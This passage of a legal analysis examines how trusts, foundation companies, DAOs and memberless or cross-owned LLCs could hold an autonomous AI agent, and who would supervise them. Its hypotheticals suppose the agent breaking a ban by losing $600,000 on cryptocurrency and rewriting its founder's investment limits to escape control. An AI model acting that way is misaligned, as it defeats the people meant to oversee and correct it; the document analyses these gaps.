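Two later rulings concerned costs. The widow's side had twice asked the Hong Kong court to put a receiver in charge of the shares, despite undertakings the parties had agreed in Cayman. The enforcer asked Kawaley to make the widow's side pay the other parties' costs personally. Kawaley refused in December 2024, but he did not let the widow's side recover its own costs of two hearings from the trust. The two-day hearing on these costs itself led to a claim for more than $1 million. In June 2025 he ordered the settlor's side of the family to pay half of what the widow's side had spent on that dispute, because the settlor's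 side had ignored a settlement offer that the enforcer considered reasonable. The enforcer's own costs came out of the disputed trust assets.

These rulings show an enforcer acting independently of both branches of the family, and they show that a court may give real weight to an enforcer's opinion. But this enforcer could draw on a valuable fund and on information and arguments from two well-funded groups of relatives, and an enforcer of a purpose trust may have neither.

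### Asking for the court's blessing

Trustees facing a momentous decision can ask a judge to approve it in advance, which protects them from later claims. *In the matter of AA v JTC (Cayman) Limited* (Grand Court of the Cayman Islands, 2024) is the first published judgment on whether the enforcer of a STAR trust can do the same.

The A Trust was a purpose trust that held shares in a company. Its document required the trustee to exercise the rights attached to those shares as the enforcer instructed in writing. The enforcer had decided to give an instruction central to the trust's purpose and wanted the court's approval first. Section 48 of the Trusts Act offers this procedure only to trustees and the personal representatives of people who have died. Kawaley held that an enforcer could use it too, because section 102 gives an enforcer performing a duty the same right as a trustee to seek the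 court's advice.

Kawaley then asked the four questions that apply to trustees: whether the enforcer had the power to give the instruction, whether he had genuinely concluded that it would further the trust's purposes, whether a reasonable enforcer could have reached that conclusion, and whether he had a conflict of interest that prevented approval. The enforcer had taken legal advice and disclosed his potential conflicts, and Kawaley approved the decision.

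This is a limited check, because the judge asks only whether the decision is reasonable, not whether there is a better one. Brown explains in *STAR Trusts* that an enforcer who fails to make full and frank disclosure loses the protection.

The facts also show that an enforcer can be as much a manager as a watcher, because this one told the trustee what to do with the company. A trustee who has to obey the enforcer's instructions is poorly placed to challenge them, and the judge examined the instruction in this case only because the enforcer had asked him to.

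### Is an enforcer with nothing at stake enough?

Soon after the STAR law passed, two lawyers began to argue over whether it had created real trusts. Antony Duckworth, who drafted the law, defended it against Paul Matthews, an English trusts scholar who later became a judge.

Matthews argued that a legal duty must be owed to someone who holds the matching right. In an ordinary trust, that person is the beneficiary. An enforcer is responsible for enforcing the trust but has no claim to the property, and the beneficiaries of a STAR trust have none either. Matthews argued that if nobody else has a right to the property, it must belong either to the trustee, free of any trust, or to the settlor who gave it away.

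Duckworth's answer, which the law firm Harneys quotes, was that "under STAR the trust is a matter of obligation, not ownership". A trustee is bound because a court will enforce the trust, and an enforcer can bring the case. On this view, it does not matter whether the enforcer stands to gain.

Both sides had to address *Armitage v Nurse* (1997), an English case about a clause that excused trustees from liability for any loss unless they had caused it by actual fraud. The Court of Appeal upheld the clause, even for gross negligence. But Lord Justice Millett added that no document can remove a trustee's most basic duties. "If the beneficiaries have no rights enforceable against the trustees," he wrote, "there are no trusts." The minimum duty, he said, is to act honestly and in good faith for the beneficiaries.

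Taken literally, that sentence rules out any STAR trust whose beneficiaries are not enforcers. But Millett was discussing how far a document can excuse the trustees of an ordinary family trust, and he did not have to decide whether someone else could hold the beneficiaries' rights. Matthews also has difficulty explaining charitable trusts, which are valid although no individual owns the fund. In *The Concept of Beneficial Ownership in Express Trust*, the legal scholar Hui Jing argues that the common feature of all trusts is a concern with proper administration, which supports Duckworth.

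Hayton, in *STAR trusts*, takes a middle position. He accepts as "an anomalous necessity" that the trustee of a purpose trust can hold full ownership subject to enforceable duties, but does not accept this for a trust meant to benefit people. He advises settlors of that kind of trust to make at least one of those people an enforcer, because a foreign court might otherwise decide that the property still belongs to the settlor, whose creditors or divorcing spouse could then claim it.

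Kelvin Low revived the case against enforcers in *Non-Charitable Purpose Trusts* (2018). Low argues that an enforcer, unlike a wronged beneficiary, is not free to let the matter drop and must therefore owe a duty to enforce, but nobody holds the corresponding right. Charities avoid this problem because the attorney general's duty to enforce them is a public law duty. The STAR statute lets a trustee or another enforcer sue over the enforcer's duty, but they usually have no stake in the purpose either, so the same objection could be raised about them.

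The Cayman legislature has settled that STAR trusts are valid in the Islands, and Kawaley applied Part VIII without any suggestion otherwise. The dispute still matters abroad. Low expects these trusts to fail if their assets are in a traditional trust jurisdiction such as England. According to *Do proponents of the human beneficiary principle misunderstand the fundamental principles*, an essay from the Cambridge University Law Society, Hayton expects English courts to recognise most foreign purpose trusts that have a means of enforcement. But he thinks they would refuse if an English settlor used Cayman law to tie up English land for ever.

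A trust can be valid even if its enforcer does nothing. Jing treats the trust's validity and the enforcer's diligence as separate questions, since a means of enforcement still exists if nobody uses it. An unused means of enforcement may be enough to make the trust valid, but it does not help anyone find out where the money went.

### Bermuda, Jersey and Guernsey

Other offshore jurisdictions allow more people to go to court. Under Bermuda's Trusts (Special Provisions) Act 1989, as amended in 1998, a purpose trust does not need an enforcer. Anyone appointed under the trust to do so can ask the court to enforce it, and so can a trustee, the settlor (unless the trust document provides otherwise) and anyone else the court considers to have a sufficient interest. If none of them is able and willing to act, the attorney general can apply.

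Jersey requires the trust document to provide for an enforcer and for a replacement whenever the post is empty. The enforcer has a duty to enforce the purposes and cannot also be a trustee, whereas Part VIII of the Cayman statute does not expressly forbid one person from holding both roles. Jersey's court can also give other people permission to apply to it. Guernsey's rules are similar. *Non charitable purpose trusts in the Channel Islands*, which discusses the bill behind them, explains that the trust document must provide for an enforcer.

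Bermuda's approach is the most useful if a purpose trust's insiders fail, because it lets an outsider with a good reason ask to be heard and provides a public official as a last resort. Low doubts that such an official solves the theoretical problem, but in practice an attorney general can at least sue a trustee when nobody else will, provided someone reports the breach.

### A STAR trust that operates an AI agent

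OpenLaws, a start-up that sells legal tools for AI agents, suggests in *No Human Required* (2026) a trust with the purpose of "operating and maintaining an autonomous AI agent". The founder would appoint a trustee and an enforcer, and the agent would operate without a human owner. The post does not explain what happens when something goes wrong.

Suppose Maya has built an agent that translates instruction manuals for a fee. A company owns the software, holds the bank account and signs contracts with customers. Maya gives the company $2 million and transfers all its shares to Harbour, a licensed Cayman trust company, to hold on a STAR trust. The trust's purpose is to provide the translation service and improve the agent, and the trust document forbids speculative investments. Harbour supplies the company's only director, who carries out whatever the agent decides. Oscar, a retired accountant,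 is the enforcer and has a duty to act.

Maya needs to word the purpose carefully. Hayton warns that holding a company's shares is only a means to an end, and he questions whether maintaining the company's activities is a sufficient purpose by itself. He sees less difficulty if the trustee must spend the income on those activities. Maya should also define what counts as the same agent, because if the developer withdraws the underlying AI model, someone must decide whether a replacement running on another model still fits the purpose. The trust document could give that decision to Oscar. Otherwise Harbour might have to ask the court to reform the trust.

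**Who learns of a breach?** If the agent invested $600,000 of the company's money in cryptocurrency and lost it all, Harbour's director could see the loss on the bank statements. Oscar could easily miss it, because Harbour's annual record has to list the trust's property, which is the company's shares, not its bank balance. He can ask Harbour for information about the trust, but the statute does not specify whether that includes the company's accounts or the agent's activity logs. Customers would have no reason to suspect a problem while their translations kept arriving. Maya could reduce the risk by giving Oscar direct access to the bank account and the logs, so that he does not depend on Harbour to send them.

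Oscar can sue Harbour for letting the company break the terms of the trust. If he wins, Harbour must make good the trust's loss. But the trust document might contain a clause like the one in *Armitage*, which could excuse Harbour for carelessly failing to supervise the agent, though not for dishonesty. Such a clause could work in a STAR trust because STAR trusts follow ordinary trust law wherever Part VIII does not change it, and Cayman trust law largely matches English law. Oscar could still ask the court to replace Harbour or order it to stop the trading, but Harbour would not have to make good the $600,000. A trustee that lets software make the decisions is more likely to be careless than dishonest, so this clause could matter more than any other in the document.

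**Who pays for the suit?** An enforcer performing a duty has the same right as a trustee to recover proper expenses from the fund. Oscar could also ask the court to approve the spending in advance. If he wins, the judge may order Harbour to pay much of the bill. But the G Trust litigation was expensive, and even a far smaller case could use up a good part of the remaining $1.4 million. If the agent had lost everything, the fund would have no money to reimburse Oscar, and he would be risking his own savings. Maya could set aside money for enforcement that neither the agent nor Harbour can touch.

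If Oscar, the enforcer, does nothing, Harbour, the trustee, can sue him or ask the court for a new enforcer. If he is plainly unwilling to act, Harbour must go to court within thirty days. But Harbour is the party Oscar should be suing, so it benefits from his inaction. To convict Harbour of failing to go to court, a prosecutor would have to prove it knew the trust had no willing enforcer, and Harbour could point out that Oscar still answered its letters.

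Maya cannot step in just because she is the settlor. She could have made herself a second enforcer, but Hayton warns that if the enforcer is the settlor or a stooge, and the trustee always does as the enforcer directs, a court may treat the trust as a sham and the property as still belonging to the settlor.

If Harbour and Oscar colluded to sell the company and share the proceeds, no one else inside the trust could sue. They would have committed theft, so the police could act, and Harbour could lose its licence. If another trustee replaced Harbour, the new trustee could sue to recover the money. But someone would first have to discover what happened, and only Harbour and Oscar have a right to see the records. An unpaid supplier might uncover the sale while chasing a debt, but could claim only what the company owed.

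Maya could make collusion harder by leaving whatever remains at the end of the trust to a children's hospital and appointing the hospital as a second enforcer. She would have to appoint it because, unlike Trinity Hall in *Re Thompson*, the hospital could not go to court merely because it stood to receive the leftover money. As an enforcer, it could demand information, sue Harbour, and sue Oscar if he neglected his duty. The hospital would have a reason to stop Harbour wasting the money, but it would also profit if the agent failed and the trust ended.

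She should be more careful about appointing a business that the agent pays. The statute defines a beneficiary as anyone who may gain from the trust, even indirectly. Read literally, this could include the company that rents servers to the agent. If that company were the only enforcer, it might need only a right to act, with no duty to do so, and it would have a financial reason to keep the agent spending.

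In *A Proposal for Flexibility in Private and Public Express Trust Enforcement*, Gillen (2016) recommends allowing courts to let other people enforce any kind of trust, unless the settlor indicates otherwise. A former employee who noticed the missing money could then ask a judge for permission to sue Harbour. Maya could still rule this out in the trust document, and a founder who wanted an agent to operate without interference might well do so.

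## Who supervises a foundation that has no members?

Instead of using a trust, Maya could put her translation agent into a foundation, a legal person that has its own property and objects but usually no owner. The foundation can hold the bank account and sign the customers' contracts itself, so Maya would not need Harbour to hold any shares. But she would lose the protection of the STAR rules, which require an enforcer who is willing to act. Cayman, Jersey, Guernsey and Denmark each have different rules on who supervises a foundation's board.

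### How a Cayman company loses its members

The Cayman Islands created its version in 2017 by adapting the ordinary company. Under the *Foundation Companies Act (2025 Revision)* (2025), Maya would register a company whose constitution consists of a memorandum and articles. The memorandum must describe the company's objects, forbid dividends to members and provide for any property left over when the company ends. The objects do not have to benefit anyone, so "providing translations and improving the agent" would be acceptable.

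The memorandum can also allow the company to stop having members. When the last member resigns, the company keeps its legal existence and all its powers, as long as it still has at least one supervisor. It cannot admit new members later unless the constitution expressly allows this.

Under the Act, a supervisor is any non-member whom the constitution gives an unconditional right to attend and vote at general meetings, even if that person has no power or duty to supervise. Unless the constitution forbids it, a supervisor can also be a director, and the company need not have any supervisor who isn't one. Oscar could therefore be both the only director and the only supervisor.

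### What a supervisor can see and do

Supervisors count as "interested persons", as do members, people entitled to become members or supervisors, and anyone the constitution adds. By default, an interested person can demand accounts and explanations from the directors. An interested person can also sue the directors on the company's behalf whenever a shareholder of an ordinary company could. If Oscar were a supervisor but not a director, he could ask why the agent had put $600,000 into cryptocurrency, and sue any director whose breach of duty had allowed it.

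The constitution can remove both rights and leave Oscar with only his vote. Beneficiaries have no rights unless the constitution grants them.

Maya would also have to make the purpose enforceable. A foundation company has a duty to carry out its objects only if the memorandum says so and provides for someone who can sue to enforce that duty. Without such a clause, Oscar could still sue directors who broke their duties to the company, but nobody could sue the company itself for giving up translation.

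The Act includes a much stricter model constitution, which requires at least two directors and lets supervisors inspect the books. A supervisor who becomes a director stops being a supervisor unless the founder or a two-thirds vote allows them to hold both roles. After the founder's death, the company must have at least two supervisors who are not directors. If no members remain by then, the supervisors will usually be the only people who can vote at general meetings, and they can remove a director by a simple majority.

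Companies can ignore the model, which also has gaps. A living founder can dismiss any supervisor, or close the company and take its remaining assets. Supervisors can also choose their own successors, so a careless supervisor may appoint another careless one.

### The secretary and the court

A foundation company must have a secretary who holds a Cayman licence, or other official permission, to provide company management services. The constitution cannot abolish this office. Before the company accepts a gift, the secretary must confirm that the gift appears to raise no objection under the laws on money laundering and terrorism. The company must also ensure that its directors give the secretary the information needed to comply with those laws. Directors of a company that breaks these rules face up to five years in prison, unless they show that they were not to blame.

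These checks concern where money comes from. A secretary who has cleared Maya's $2 million has no duty under the Act to find out whether the agent still translates anything.

The Grand Court can appoint or remove directors, or wind the company up, if there are too few directors or they are not dealing with the company's business. It has similar powers over supervisors who are missing or inactive. Directors, officers, interested persons and anyone else the constitution authorises can apply to the court, and so can the secretary unless the constitution says otherwise.

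The Act requires directors and officers to go to court if the directorship has broken down, but not if supervision has. It is weaker here than the STAR law, which punishes a trustee for knowingly failing to report that a trust has no willing enforcer. The Act is more generous when a purpose becomes obsolete, because any interested person in a foundation company can take the problem to court, whereas in a STAR trust only the trustee must do so.

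Only the directors, the supervisor and the secretary have a default right to apply. If the directors and the supervisor are both happy to let the agent drift, that leaves the secretary, whom the directors can dismiss under the model constitution once they have found a licensed replacement. A customer or former employee has no right to apply under these provisions.

### Guardians in Jersey and Guernsey

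Jersey's Foundations Law of 2009 and Guernsey's of 2012 give substantive duties to a "guardian", who supervises the foundation's board, which both laws call a council.

| | Cayman supervisor | Jersey guardian | Guernsey guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the law requires one | When the company has no members | Always | When the foundation has a purpose without beneficiaries, or beneficiaries with no right to information |
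| Duty to watch the board | Only if the constitution imposes one | Must take reasonable steps to see that the council does its job | Must act in good faith to enforce the constitution and purpose |
| Can also sit on the board | Yes, unless the constitution forbids it | Only the founder or the council's licensed member can | No |

Guernsey's rule best suits an entity like Maya's because it requires a separate watcher when no beneficiary can find out what is happening. Jersey's exception for the founder would let Maya both sit on the council and be its guardian. None of the three laws gives the watcher a financial stake in the purpose.

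### The ENS Foundation

Blockchain projects often have the opposite problem from Maya's, with thousands of people who want a say but no legal person that can sign a contract. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that decides by token votes and acts through software on a blockchain. A DAO controls the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which replaces long blockchain addresses with readable names. The ENS Foundation, a Cayman foundation company with no shareholders, acts for the DAO in the outside world.

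The foundation's supervisor is DS Limited, a Cayman firm, according to ENS's documentation, which estimates that supervision costs $30,000 a year. The firm must make sure that the directors do their jobs in accordance with Cayman law. The token holders have more power than the supervisor, because the foundation's articles let them vote to appoint or remove a director, a member or the supervisor. They can also order the directors to wind up the foundation and give its assets to a charity or another foundation.

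The Act gives interested persons the right to see the accounts and the right to sue. Token holders do not become interested persons merely because they can vote a director out; the articles would have to give them that status.

Token holders tried to remove one of the directors, Brantly Millegan, in early 2022, after a 2016 tweet resurfaced in which he had condemned homosexuality and abortion, among other things. Millegan defended these views in public. The proposal, published by ENS, relied on the clause in the articles about appointing and removing directors. Each token carried one vote. The proposal failed, with 43.39% of votes against removal, 37.51% in favour and 19% abstaining (CoinDesk, 2022). CoinDesk's *ENS and the Limitations of DAO Governance* (2022) pointed out that Millegan had voted against his own removal, and that ENS had no standard for when voters with a conflict of interest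 should abstain.

The complaint was about public statements that anyone could read, so the vote tested whether token holders could organise a removal, but not whether they would notice a director misusing the foundation's money. Millegan later resigned, and the token holders elected a successor who, in a candidate statement also published by ENS, called the role "purely ceremonial" and argued that directors should rubber-stamp whatever the DAO approved. Directors who do this offer little protection against a bad vote.

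In August 2026 the DAO gave the foundation much more to do, as Tally's *[Executable] Next Era of ENS DAO* (2026) sets out. A five-seat board now oversees a full-time executive director and an endowment of about $65 million. Its members are ENS founder Nick Johnson, the executive director and three independent directors. Transactions from the endowment normally wait nine days, during which a separate Security Council can cancel them. The council can therefore stop a bad payment before the money has gone, which a supervisor who reads the accounts afterwards cannot do.

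Token holders kept the power to remove directors. The foundation's bylaws are to describe a procedure in which petitioners give their grounds, the board responds, and the director can publish a defence, with thirty days between petition and vote. A valid removal vote takes effect even if nobody follows this procedure, so the board cannot use the procedure to block a removal. A new conflict-of-interest policy bars directors from voting on their own removal. However, the policy governs the board and the executive director in their work for the foundation, and does not clearly stop a director from voting as a token holder, as Millegan did.

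Critics doubted that token holders were independent enough to use these powers. Johnson runs ENS Labs, the company that develops the software. One participant in the forum discussion *[Draft] [Executable] Next Era of ENS DAO* alleged that the company controlled most of the voting supply and was "in fact the DAO". Another participant in that discussion objected that voters had to accept the restructuring and the whole board in a single vote. A rival proposal, *[Temp Check] Empowering an Independent ENS Foundation for Accountability*, would have given four of the five seats to independent directors and left custody of the money with the DAO.

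The allegation about ENS Labs came from an opponent who gave no figures, but turnout is easier to check. The restructuring received about 1.27 million token votes in favor and 480,000 against. ENS (2026) puts the DAO's own holding at 54.6% of all tokens, or about 54.6 million. The votes cast, including abstentions, therefore came to less than 2% of the total supply and about 4% of the tokens the DAO does not hold. At that turnout, a fairly small group could decide whether a director stays, whoever its members are.

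### dYdX and its enforcers

The cryptocurrency exchange dYdX began with purpose trusts. In its *Legal Framework for Non-U.S. Trusts in DAOs* (2022), the dYdX Foundation recommended Guernsey because a trust there needs neither government approval nor a licensed local trustee, which Cayman would have required. Under this design, an enforcer can obtain information about the trustees' spending and conflicts of interest. The trustees must remove the enforcer or a fellow trustee if token holders vote for it, and cannot do so without such a vote. Token holders can also end the trust and send its assets elsewhere, but not to themselves.

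The first trust, created in 2022, received $752,000 worth of tokens to spend on grants. Its enforcer was Reverie, the company that had put together the proposal for the trust, according to Blockworks' *What Is a SubDAO?*. A second trust followed that December to run operations. Reverie was one of its three trustees, and George Beall was its enforcer, according to the dYdX Foundation's *Exploring the dYdX Operations subDAO's near future* (2023).

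Reverie and Beall both planned to leave after the first six months, just as the remaining trustees were asking for $6.6 million. In the dYdX Foundation's *dYdX Operations subDAO 2.0 AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, those trustees invited candidates for enforcer to contact them and hoped to settle the matter within about a week. They thought the post would suit an ordinary community member, whereas trustees needed a reputation in the industry. Token holders would have the final vote, but the trustees were choosing the candidates for enforcer, whose job was to supervise them.

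Companies have since replaced both trusts. In March 2024, more than 90% of votes supported moving the operations trust into a Cayman foundation company, according to The Block's *dYdX to set up legal entity in Cayman Islands, scrap existing treasury* (2024). The following year, Polkachu's *Prop 268* proposed dissolving the remaining grants trust and transferring its assets to dYdX Grants Ltd. It passed with 89.76% support, and the dYdX Foundation (2025) explained that the new company was its subsidiary, governed by the company's own directors. Instead of an enforcer with a legal duty to the purpose, the grants programme now has a parent company that can replace those directors.

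Token holders brought about all these changes by voting, and no enforcer sued. An AI-run foundation could copy the arrangement only if it had a community of token holders who cared what it did. Maya's customers want accurate manuals and would probably not read proposals about her board.

### Denmark's ownerless foundations

The best evidence on whether a business can do well without owners comes from Denmark. Foundations there control a quarter of the country's 100 largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping group Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. A founder typically makes an irrevocable gift of a controlling stake to a foundation. The foundation's board members usually choose their own successors and earn fixed fees, so they gain nothing directly when the company makes more money.

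A public authority supervises these foundations, but lightly. According to Hansmann and Thomsen's *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), officials could check whether a foundation obeyed the law and its charter, but could not interfere in business decisions. They could replace a board only for gross violations, which did not include poor management. Hansmann and Thomsen knew of only one recent case, which involved a foundation created to evade creditors. Private parties generally had no standing to sue the directors for mismanagement.

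The Danish Business Authority now reviews the registration of these foundations, according to Philea's *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe* (2024). Foundations must also declare whether they follow a set of governance recommendations. The authority may question a board that departs from a recommendation without a good reason, and can perhaps order it to comply, according to the law firm HjulmandKaptain's *Recommendations on Professional Foundations Management*. The Cayman Act gives no official a comparable role in checking whether a foundation company pursues its objects.

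Earlier studies found that companies under such boards were on average about as profitable as other companies, even though standard economic theory predicts that they will do badly because nobody with money at stake can discipline the managers. To explain this, Hansmann and Thomsen examined differences between foundations, using data on 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. They combined several features of each foundation into a measure of "managerial distance", the degree to which its identity was separate from that of the company it owned. Companies performed better when this distance was greater, and the relationship was statistically significant.

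In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) repeated the analysis with 110 companies and renamed the measure the Foundation Governance Index. They offered two explanations. A more distant board may be harder for the company's managers to win over. Its members may also identify more strongly with their role as stand-ins for the founder. They thought only the second could account for the companies' success, but their data could not clearly separate the two. The *Journal of Legal Analysis* published the paper in 2021.

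The study has other limits. Foundations were not assigned their governance at random, and a prosperous company may find it easier to support a separate foundation board. Hansmann and Thomsen tested for this and argued that most of the variation had other origins, but an association cannot rule it out. They also compared foundations with one another, partly because in several industries foundation-owned companies were much larger than any investor-owned rival.

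Evidence from elsewhere is scarcer and disputed. A study of Hershey, the American chocolate maker controlled by a charitable trust, reported strong signs of inefficiency. Hansmann and Thomsen replied that the study relied on the stock market's reaction to a single event, and that Hershey had outperformed its industry over the four years surrounding that event.

Profit is also only a partial test of whether a board has followed the foundation's purpose. It works fairly well for the Hempel Foundation, whose charter requires the board first to secure the company's future on a sound business basis and then to give to good causes. It would work less well for Maya's foundation if the agent could earn more by trading cryptocurrency than by translating.

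Self-appointing boards with little to gain have run large Danish companies competently for decades, which is evidence against the need for an owner who can sue or dismiss the board. But those boards consisted of people, and Hansmann and Thomsen's preferred explanation depends on people taking a role seriously because they identify with it. Their finding gives no reason to expect the same of an AI system that replaced the board.

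The Danish evidence does suggest where to put the humans. If Maya's foundation had a human board and owned a separate company, and the agent managed only that company, she would have something close to the Danish structure. The board would need its own source of information and the power to replace the agent. If it relied on the agent's reports and approved whatever the agent proposed, the foundation would have very little distance from its manager, and Danish companies with less of that distance tended to perform worse.

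## Can a US limited liability company exist with no members?

Maya's foundation could have a human board, and even a Cayman company without members must keep a supervisor. An American LLC that lost its last member would have neither, unless its founder had used the operating agreement to require someone to oversee it. State laws clearly allow an LLC to go without members for a few months while someone finds a replacement, but lawyers disagree about whether a founder can let it go without members permanently. Based on the wording of the statutes, a founder probably can't do this in Delaware or New York. It may be possible in states that follow the uniform LLC act, a model statute, but this appears untested in court.

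### Bayern's four steps

The argument for permanent memberless LLCs comes from Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, imagined software that runs a network of vending machines, takes payment in bitcoin and pays people to refill the machines. He wanted to know how such a business could own property and make contracts without acting for a human owner. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the method in four steps. If Maya used it for her translation agent, she would:

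1. register an LLC with herself as its only member;
2. have it adopt an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the agent decides, within any limits she chooses;
3. transfer the software and equipment to the company;
4. withdraw, leaving the company with no members.

Nobody disputes the first and third steps. The second step works because a contract can bind people to something outside it. For example, a lease can raise the rent in line with a price index, and both sides must accept the new figure even though neither chose it. Bayern generalises this point in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017), arguing that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to any observable output of an algorithm. The legal scholar Lauren Scholz has argued that contracts which defer to algorithms may be too indefinite to enforce.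 Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer agreements, and that a founder can make this one as precise as necessary.

The law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell (2025) reports two recent New York appellate decisions holding that an LLC is not bound by its own operating agreement unless it has signed it, and that only the members who signed are bound. If Maya alone had signed, the agreement would bind nobody still in the company after she left. She could avoid this by having the company sign as well.

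The fourth step is the controversial one, but the method doesn't work without it. A sole member can ordinarily rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take the profits, so as long as Maya remained a member, the agent would run the company only with her permission.

### The 90-day rule

An LLC can lose all its members by accident. Bayern gives the example of a family company whose agreement makes the surviving parent the sole member and lets the children decide within thirty days of that parent's death whether to join. If the company dissolved as soon as the parent died, the family would have to rebuild it.

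The uniform act allows an LLC to have no members for a short time. Under section 701(a)(3) of the 2006 version, an LLC dissolves on "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". If Maya, her company's only member, withdrew on 1 March and nobody replaced her, the company would dissolve at the end of May. It would still exist while someone closed it down by paying its debts and disposing of its property.

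Bayern's argument depends on whether the operating agreement can override the 90-day rule. Most of the uniform act's rules are defaults that apply unless the agreement provides otherwise. Section 110(c) lists the exceptions, which include a member's right to ask a court to dissolve the company for fraud, oppression or illegality, but not the 90-day rule. Bayern acknowledged in 2014 that the omission might be an oversight. The drafters' official comment on the 2013 revision makes that unlikely, because it describes every ground for dissolution in section 701 as a default rule except those involving a court or a state official. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on the uniform act, according to Bayern's 2019 summary on Oxford Law Blogs.

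His strongest argument is that parties can normally opt out of a default rule entirely, so Maya's agreement could provide that the company never dissolves for lack of members.

A judge could still hesitate to let the company continue indefinitely without members. The comment is guidance, not part of the statute, and extending the 90 days to 180 is a smaller change than removing the limit. The 2013 revision also lets people entitled to the company's profits admit a new member before the 90 days run out, which suggests that the drafters saw the gap as time to find one. The act also defines an operating agreement as an agreement "of all the members", so once Maya has gone, it is unclear whose agreement keeps the company in existence.

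### Delaware and New York

Delaware's rule is less helpful to Bayern's argument. Under section 18-801(a)(4) of its LLC act, a company dissolves "at any time there are no members", subject to exceptions. The company survives if the last member's personal representative agrees to continue it and either joins as a member or nominates someone who will, or if a new member joins under a clause in the LLC agreement written for this situation. Either must happen within 90 days unless the LLC agreement sets a different limit. In both cases the new membership takes effect from the moment the last member left, so in law the company was never without a member.

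A founder can therefore change how long the company may wait for a new member, but the section does not clearly let her do without one. If Maya allowed 500 years, the company's survival would still depend on someone joining before the time ran out. The nearby wording also counts against Bayern, because the provision on having no members lacks the phrase "unless otherwise provided" in the agreement, which begins the provision on dissolution by a members' vote.

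Section 18-1101(b) declares a policy of giving "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract". That policy would help Bayern's argument if section 18-801 were ambiguous, but it is a weak reason to ignore a condition that the legislature stated explicitly.

New York allows 180 days or "other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), a study of American, German, Swiss and British law by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, treats this as permission for a company to have no members for as long as the agreement provides. But the same objection applies, because the period in New York, as in Delaware, is the time allowed for the last member's representative to continue the company and bring in a member.

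Maya could register the LLC in a state with favourable law and do business elsewhere, because courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs. Bayern suggests Virginia as the clearest example, because he reads its statute as setting no default limit on how long an LLC can exist without members.

### Scherer's objection

The lawyer Matthew Scherer, Bayern's most persistent critic, argues in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless", a line Bayern quotes. As Bayern describes it, much of the argument rests on definitions. New York's act, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". Scherer also argues that the uniform act requires either members or managers to run the company, and that judges would reject Bayern's result as absurd.

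Bayern has good answers to the arguments based on statutory definitions. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and the same act lets some companies continue after they lose their last member. The uniform act defines a member-managed LLC as one that is not manager-managed, so every LLC is one or the other, even if it has no members. The Uniform Law Commission, which writes the uniform acts, has told its drafters since 1953 not to put substantive rules into definitions.

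Bayern's argument from "shelf" companies is weaker. Lawyers register these LLCs before finding a first member, and he cites them to show that legislators have already accepted memberless companies. But under the 2006 uniform act, the registration becomes void unless the organiser confirms within 90 days that the company has a member. The example therefore supports only another short period without members.

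Scherer's narrower claim, that a memberless LLC can exist only briefly, is harder to dismiss. Delaware's exceptions, the shelf rule and the 2013 revision all treat the absence of members as a problem to be fixed soon. The drafters' comment that the 90-day rule is only a default counts against the claim. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepts much of Bayern's wider argument but, citing Scherer, calls Bayern's reading of both the New York and uniform acts "questionable".

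### What a court might do

In his 2019 essay, Bayern tries to predict how courts would react, but he cites no decision on an LLC that a founder left permanently without members. He draws his comparisons from older controversies, such as the one over single-shareholder companies, which lawyers once regarded as a loophole and courts came to accept.

Bayern also expects any challenge to come late. In his example, a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when it is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC. He asks what a judge could sensibly do at that point, since returning the house to the seller would be unfair. An online service might have completed millions of transactions by then.

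But a judge could hold that the company had dissolved 90 days after its last member left, treat its past contracts as valid and require it to wind up. Under the uniform act, the last member's legal representative may take charge of the winding up. If nobody does, people entitled to the company's profits can choose someone or ask a court to supervise. A ruling against Bayern's argument could therefore put a human back in control without taking the house from anyone who had paid for it.

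Bayern also thinks the neighbours would have no standing to sue, and offers this as a reason to expect memberless companies to survive. It is equally a reason to worry about them, because a company can last for years on a doubtful reading of the law if nobody is entitled to challenge it.

Some later writers treat the point as settled. In 2023 Daniel Gervais and John Nay published an article in *Science* on "interspecific law", meaning law that would cover AI systems as well as people. The Lifeboat Foundation's notice of the article, *New analysis in Science explores artificial intelligence and interspecific law*, asserts that the legal framework for zero-member LLCs "already exists". Technical.ly reports that some states allow an LLC with no human owner, and gives the example of a company whose partners have all died. Under the 90-day rule, such a company dissolves by default unless someone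 joins, so the example shows only that an LLC can be without members temporarily.

### Two companies that own each other

Bayern's second method avoids the 90-day rule. Maya could register two LLCs, North and South, each with an operating agreement that puts the agent in charge. She would make each company a member of the other, then withdraw from both. Each company would still have one member, so the 90-day period would not start, even though neither company would have a human member.

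LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, accepts that this would work and calls the pair a "dyad". The statutes require a member to be a "person", but they define the word to include companies. Corporate law has a rule against a similar arrangement. A Delaware corporation cannot vote its own shares, or have a subsidiary vote them, because its directors could then keep themselves in office. Bayern notes that LLC statutes typically have no such rule, and that the scheme would work even if neither company ever voted.

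LoPucki believes that corporations could do the same. Delaware requires a board of directors "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the corporation's certificate. To test this, he registered BA 230 Corporation with a certificate stating that it had no board and that BA 230 LLC would manage it. The state accepted the filing. This is evidence that officials would not refuse to register such a company, but accepting a certificate is not a ruling that every clause in it is valid.

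The cross-owned pair is more legally secure than the memberless LLC, but in one respect it gives the software more freedom. Nobody can amend a memberless company's agreement unless the agreement provides a way. North and South can ordinarily amend each other's agreements, because each is the other's only member. If the agent controls both companies, it could delete Maya's ban on speculative investments from both agreements. Before leaving, she would have to make the agreements very difficult to amend. Bayern points out that the uniform act lets an agreement require an outsider's approval for any change.

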